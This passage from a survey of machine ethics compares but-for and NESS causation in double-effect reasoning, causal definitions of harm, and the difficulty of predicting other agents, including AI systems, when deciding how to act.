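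Lindner and Bentzen's principle can forbid acts that hurt nobody. For example, Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia. This is impermissible because he uses Alice as a means and her happiness is not one of his goals. It would become permissible if he made her happiness a goal too. The principle can also permit a harmful means that the doctrine of double effect, strictly applied, would forbid. Bob may amputate his own leg to survive, since he benefits from the goal.

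However, the principle does not require Bob to save Alice from drowning, because he is not using her if he walks past. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a rule that, among permissible acts, an agent should choose one whose goals benefit the most people.

They concede that but-for causation fails in cases of preemption, but their examples do not need anything more sophisticated. HERA's version of double effect relies on the same test. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) restates two of its conditions while describing Juno, a reimplementation of HERA:

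$$(x\leadsto y\ \wedge\ u(x)<0)\Rightarrow u(y)<0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{c}u(c)>0$$

Here $x\leadsto y$ means that x is a but-for cause of y, and u is the value of a consequence. No bad consequence may bring about a good one, and the total value of all consequences must be greater than zero.

### Pushing two men

The reliance on but-for causation leaves a gap that a variant of the footbridge case exposes. The variant comes from none of these papers. An agent pushes *two* men off the bridge together. The trolley hits and kills both at the same instant, and either body would have been enough to stop it:

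$$hit_1=push\qquad hit_2=push\qquad saved=hit_1\vee hit_2$$

Let each man's death have a value of −1 and the rescue of the five a value of 5. Assume that pushing is neutral in itself and that the agent intends only the rescue.

1. If the trolley had not hit the first man, the second man's body would still have stopped it. The first death is therefore not a but-for cause of the rescue, and neither is the second.
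2. No bad consequence brings about a good one, so the first of HERA's two conditions holds.
3. The values add up to 5 − 2 = 3, so the second condition holds as well, and the push is permissible.
4. Under the NESS test, each collision is sufficient to stop the trolley. Each death is therefore a cause of the rescue and a means to it, and double effect forbids the push.

| | But-for test | NESS test |
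|---|---|---|
| Push one man | his death is a means: impermissible | his death is a means: impermissible |
| Push two men | neither death is a means: permissible | both deaths are means: impermissible |

Under the but-for test, the agent may not kill one man to save five others but may kill two men to save them. The Kantian principle, on the first reading, has the same loophole unless the programmer also lists the push itself as something that affects the men.

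The NESS verdict is better here. HERA could reach the same verdict and keep its structural models if it used the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and treated every part of a cause as a means. Under that definition, the two deaths together cause the rescue.

### What counts as harm

In these programs a list of rights, values or numbers determines which events are bad. That does not settle whether an act *harmed* somebody. On the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent acted differently. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, reject this account and propose a causal one. An act harms a person if it meets two conditions:

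- **H1.** The outcome is worse for her than a default level of well-being.
- **H2.** The act, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

The harm is *strict* if a third condition also holds:

- **H3.** The alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse.

For H2 they use the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

In one example, a military drone tries to protect a camp of refugees from rebels in a nearby camp who are about to kill them all. It tries to bomb the rebels but hits the refugees' camp and kills them. If the drone had done nothing, the rebels would have killed the refugees anyway, so on the comparative account the refugees were no worse off and the drone did not harm them.

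On the causal account, the bombing did harm the refugees. The case has the same structure as the Suzy and Billy case. The rebels did not actually kill anybody, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove the bombing, the refugees live. The bombing therefore caused their deaths, and if the default is that they are alive, the outcome is worse than the default. The harm is also strict, because doing nothing would have led to an equally bad outcome rather than a worse one.

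If the rebels would have killed the refugees slightly more painfully, H3 fails and the harm is no longer strict. It seems wrong for the more serious verdict to depend on such a small difference.

H3 makes more sense in another of their cases. To avoid a stationary car ahead, an autonomous car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him more severely. His well-being is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the car. If we hold fixed that he did not hit the stationary car and remove the turn into the fence, he is unhurt, so the autonomous car harmed him. But without the turn he would actually have hit the stationary car, which was worse, so the harm was not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

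Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If he is right that he could have, adding the alert to the model as an option makes the harm strict. The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options the car should have had, but it does not settle who is right.

The default separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been with the gift, so this is harm on the comparative account. Beckers and colleagues set the default at Robin having no clubs, so H1 fails. If Batman had bought him a set every year, the default could be higher. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip may harm a waiter in the United States but not in Europe. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends the definition to cover how much harm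 was done.

Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default and regard disagreement about it as a feature of their account. In ACE, the default would have to belong to the model of the Good, because what people are entitled to expect is not a causal fact. A finding of harm could then vary with ethical views while the finding of causation stayed the same.

*Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares what the agent did with a default *action*, instead of using a default level of well-being. Beckers and colleagues object that an agent who performs the default action can then never do harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did not harm the patient, although the drug clearly did. *Counterfactual harm* replies that the two definitions nearly coincide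 in simple deterministic cases, where we get strict harm by trying every possible default action, taking the largest harm and adding a cut-off. This is right for those cases, but trying every action gives up the idea that one of them is the default.

### Choosing before others have chosen

The drone chose the act with the best expected result for the refugees, given the information it had, but it still harmed them. A finding of harm therefore does not show that the agent chose wrongly. An agent also cannot consult such a finding before it acts.

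ACE handles choice by simulating each available act and evaluating it as if it had already happened. This is adequate in the medical case, where only the doctor acts and the results are fixed. When others can act, the simulation must also include their choices. Someone has to predict those choices, unless the case is in the past and an investigator can enter them as facts.

In the example of the two factories by the lake, the manager of the medicine factory expects the speaker factory to start first. In her simulation, the lake is already over the threshold when her waste arrives, so she does not cause the harm, and a principle that forbids only actions that cause harm permits her to start. The manager of the speaker factory reasons the same way, expecting the medicine factory to start first. Both factories start at the same time, and each is a cause of the village's loss of drinking water.

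The scenario tests from 2018 do not require the prediction in this case. Starting either factory makes an avoidable breakdown certain whatever the other manager does, so a principle based on elicited and extrinsic necessity would forbid both decisions. The principle would fail if the breakdown required waste from both factories, because neither decision would then make the harm certain and it would permit each of them.

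Prediction is no easier when the other agent is an AI system. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a system has an internal causal model, that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the setting where we observe it, and that the system chooses whatever is best according to that model. Even then, its past behaviour only partly determines what it will do in other settings.

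Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models fit everything observed so far, but the AI would choose the first treatment for these patients under one model and the second under the other. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone does not reveal how much harm a system believes its decisions will do. In some cases their bounds rule out particular decisions, which may be enough if those are the dangerous ones.

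### Deterministic, hand-written domains

Sarmiento and colleagues assume that time is discrete and that the result of every act is certain. In the 2017 medical case, for example, a treatment's success rate becomes a fixed number of cures among 100 patients, so the program cannot represent the risk to an individual patient.

A programmer also has to write every domain by hand. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) makes this criticism of HERA, whose agents cannot revise their causal models when they encounter new information or a new environment. Sarmiento and colleagues use compulsory vaccination to show what a programmer could miss. Whether a government may require a vaccine looks like a conflict between personal liberty and collective safety, but the question changes if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and again if most of those people belong to one ethnic group. If the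 model left out the allergies, the program's verdict would be worthless even though it applied its principles correctly.

Evaluation has hardly gone beyond thought experiments. The 2015 program agrees with real data on people's judgments of the switch and the push, but the comparison covers only these two cases, both standard illustrations of double effect. The examples involving treatments, flowers and factories are invented. In 2018, Lindner and Bentzen were studying whether people find Kantian reasoning appropriate in social robots.

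According to SCAI, Sorbonne University's centre for artificial intelligence, Sarmiento's doctoral project planned to validate its models on real cases from health technology, social robotics and autonomous cars. The group's 2022 paper on causation still uses the invented lake example.
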